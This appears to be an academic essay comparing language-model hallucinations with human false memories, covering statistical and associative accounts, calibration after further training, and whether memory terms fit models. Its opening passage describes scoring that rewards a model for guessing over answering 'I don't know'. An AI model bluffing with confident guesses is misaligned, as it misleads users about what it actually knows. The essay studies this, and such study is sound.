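Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions reliably and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If one model guesses on all 40 of the others, it averages 64 correct answers and 36 errors. The other answers "I don't know" to those 40 and makes no errors, but it ranks lower because it scores only 60. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth might give partial credit.

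People also bluff in exams, but bluffing can't explain the standard false memory. Roediger and McDermott told their students not to guess, and the students still recalled "sleep".

### What each explanation leaves out

The statistical account explains errors that association does not. A model that gives three different dates for Kalai's birthday isn't following a strong link to any of them. The account also covers tasks that a model is badly suited to, such as counting letters when its input comes in multi-letter tokens. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". A related reasoning model spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

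Association does better at explaining which wrong answer a model gives. The birthday theorem assumes that the correct answers are random, so no wrong date is more plausible than another. It can't predict that a model will give Chicago as Obama's birthplace. His real birthplace appears in many texts, and Kalai and colleagues say that large models seldom get such facts wrong. But Simhi and colleagues found confident errors on questions that a model had answered correctly in every earlier attempt, so missing facts can't explain these errors. The errors remained across a range of cut-offs for what counted as confident.

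Kalai and colleagues also prove a broader theorem. Roughly, a model's error rate is at least twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. In principle this covers associative errors, since a model that gives "Obama was born in Chicago" too high a probability has misclassified it. But the theorem doesn't predict which statements a model will misclassify, so predicting the Obama error also requires an account of association.

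### A model's confidence depends on its training

Training after pretraining can change a model's confidence as well as its willingness to answer. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred answers. Simhi and colleagues found that confident errors were a more severe problem after instruction tuning. A finding about a model's confidence may therefore hold for only one version of the model, even though other versions have much the same knowledge.

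Later training can change how a model answers in general, whereas a warning in an experiment may only make a person more cautious for one test. Researchers who compare people with a model should therefore say which version of the model they tested, and ideally test it both before and after the later training. If the model were overconfident only after that training, the likely cause would be the training rather than how the model recalls facts.

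Published error rates for language models are also hard to compare with human ones. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, all but one said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. A rate that includes answers such as "I'm not sure, but maybe Chicago" isn't comparable to the rate at which people confidently recognize lures.

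### Can a model have a vivid false memory?

People often say they can relive hearing a word that nobody spoke. A model can write "I clearly remember reading that", but it learned to produce such sentences from text people wrote. It could produce them whether or not it had any experience of remembering, so the wording can't show that it did.

*The Illusion-Illusion* (2024) discusses a similar problem with models that describe images, which sometimes report an optical illusion in a picture that only resembles a famous illusion. The paper acknowledges the worry that these models have no subjective sense of how things appear and only output text in response to an image. A model could write that two lines "look unequal but are the same length" because people write this about similar pictures.

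Human reports of vividness are also only words, but psychologists have more reason to trust them. Psychologists have memories of their own and know that other people have similar brains. They can also ask for details, such as which voice spoke the word. The reports can still be wrong, but remember/know judgments from a model would lack even this support.

### Should researchers use memory terms for models?

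Barman and colleagues make the boldest case for the comparison. They argue that it is more than an analogy because any system that organizes information by meaning and retrieves it by similarity will make human-like errors, whatever it is made of.

Their evidence includes forgetting as well as critical lures. They stored 1,000 facts spread over 30 simulated days and measured how retrieval accuracy fell with age, using a power law in which accuracy is proportional to time raised to the power −b, so a higher b means faster forgetting. b rose from about 0.009 with no competing items to 0.46 with 10,000, close to the human value of about 0.5. They conclude that competition between memories causes most of the forgetting.

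The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Barman and colleagues chose how many competitors to add, and b rose steadily as they added more. Competition also had almost no effect when the vectors had at least 256 effective dimensions, meaning that they varied substantially in that many independent directions. Organizing information by meaning is therefore not enough to produce this kind of forgetting. Barman and colleagues reply that the embedding models they examined have only about 16 effective dimensions, even though their vectors contain hundreds of numbers.

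*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) compares DRM lures and the Moses illusion with model errors, and defends the more modest position that such errors don't show that models lack minds. People who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark still know that the story is about Noah, so failure on a slightly altered question doesn't show that an ability was never there. Critics often conclude otherwise because they expect a model with a real ability to use it reliably. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore separate competence (what a system can do) from performance (what it does on a particular occasion). They accept terms such as "knowledge" and "belief" for models under some conditions, but urge more caution about conscious experience.

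This argument can support the claim that a model knows something, but not that it remembers the way people do. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) tested four models on three kinds of faulty sentence that people tend to find acceptable. None of the models consistently showed the human pattern, and the paper concludes that language models are not cognitive models of how people process language. This is only indirect evidence about memory, and the models are now old, but it shows that systems trained on human text do not automatically make human errors.

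Critics also argue that if training to predict text fully explains a model's answer, there is no need to mention knowledge or memory. But a statistical explanation, such as the one Kalai and colleagues' theorems provide, can be compatible with a psychological one. Signal detection theory, for example, describes human recognition errors with two overlapping distributions, and nobody concludes from this that people have no memory.

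Researchers can define some memory terms in ways they can test. Kim and colleagues count a fact as accessible to a model if any rewording, instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer without adding information. Trying more variations can show that a seemingly inaccessible fact is accessible, but can't prove that a fact is inaccessible, so the number that seem inaccessible is an upper limit on the number that are. Psychologists face the same difficulty when a person can't recall something. It is reasonable to say that a model "recalls" a fact in this limited sense, but no such test could show that it "remembers" in the sense of reliving an event.
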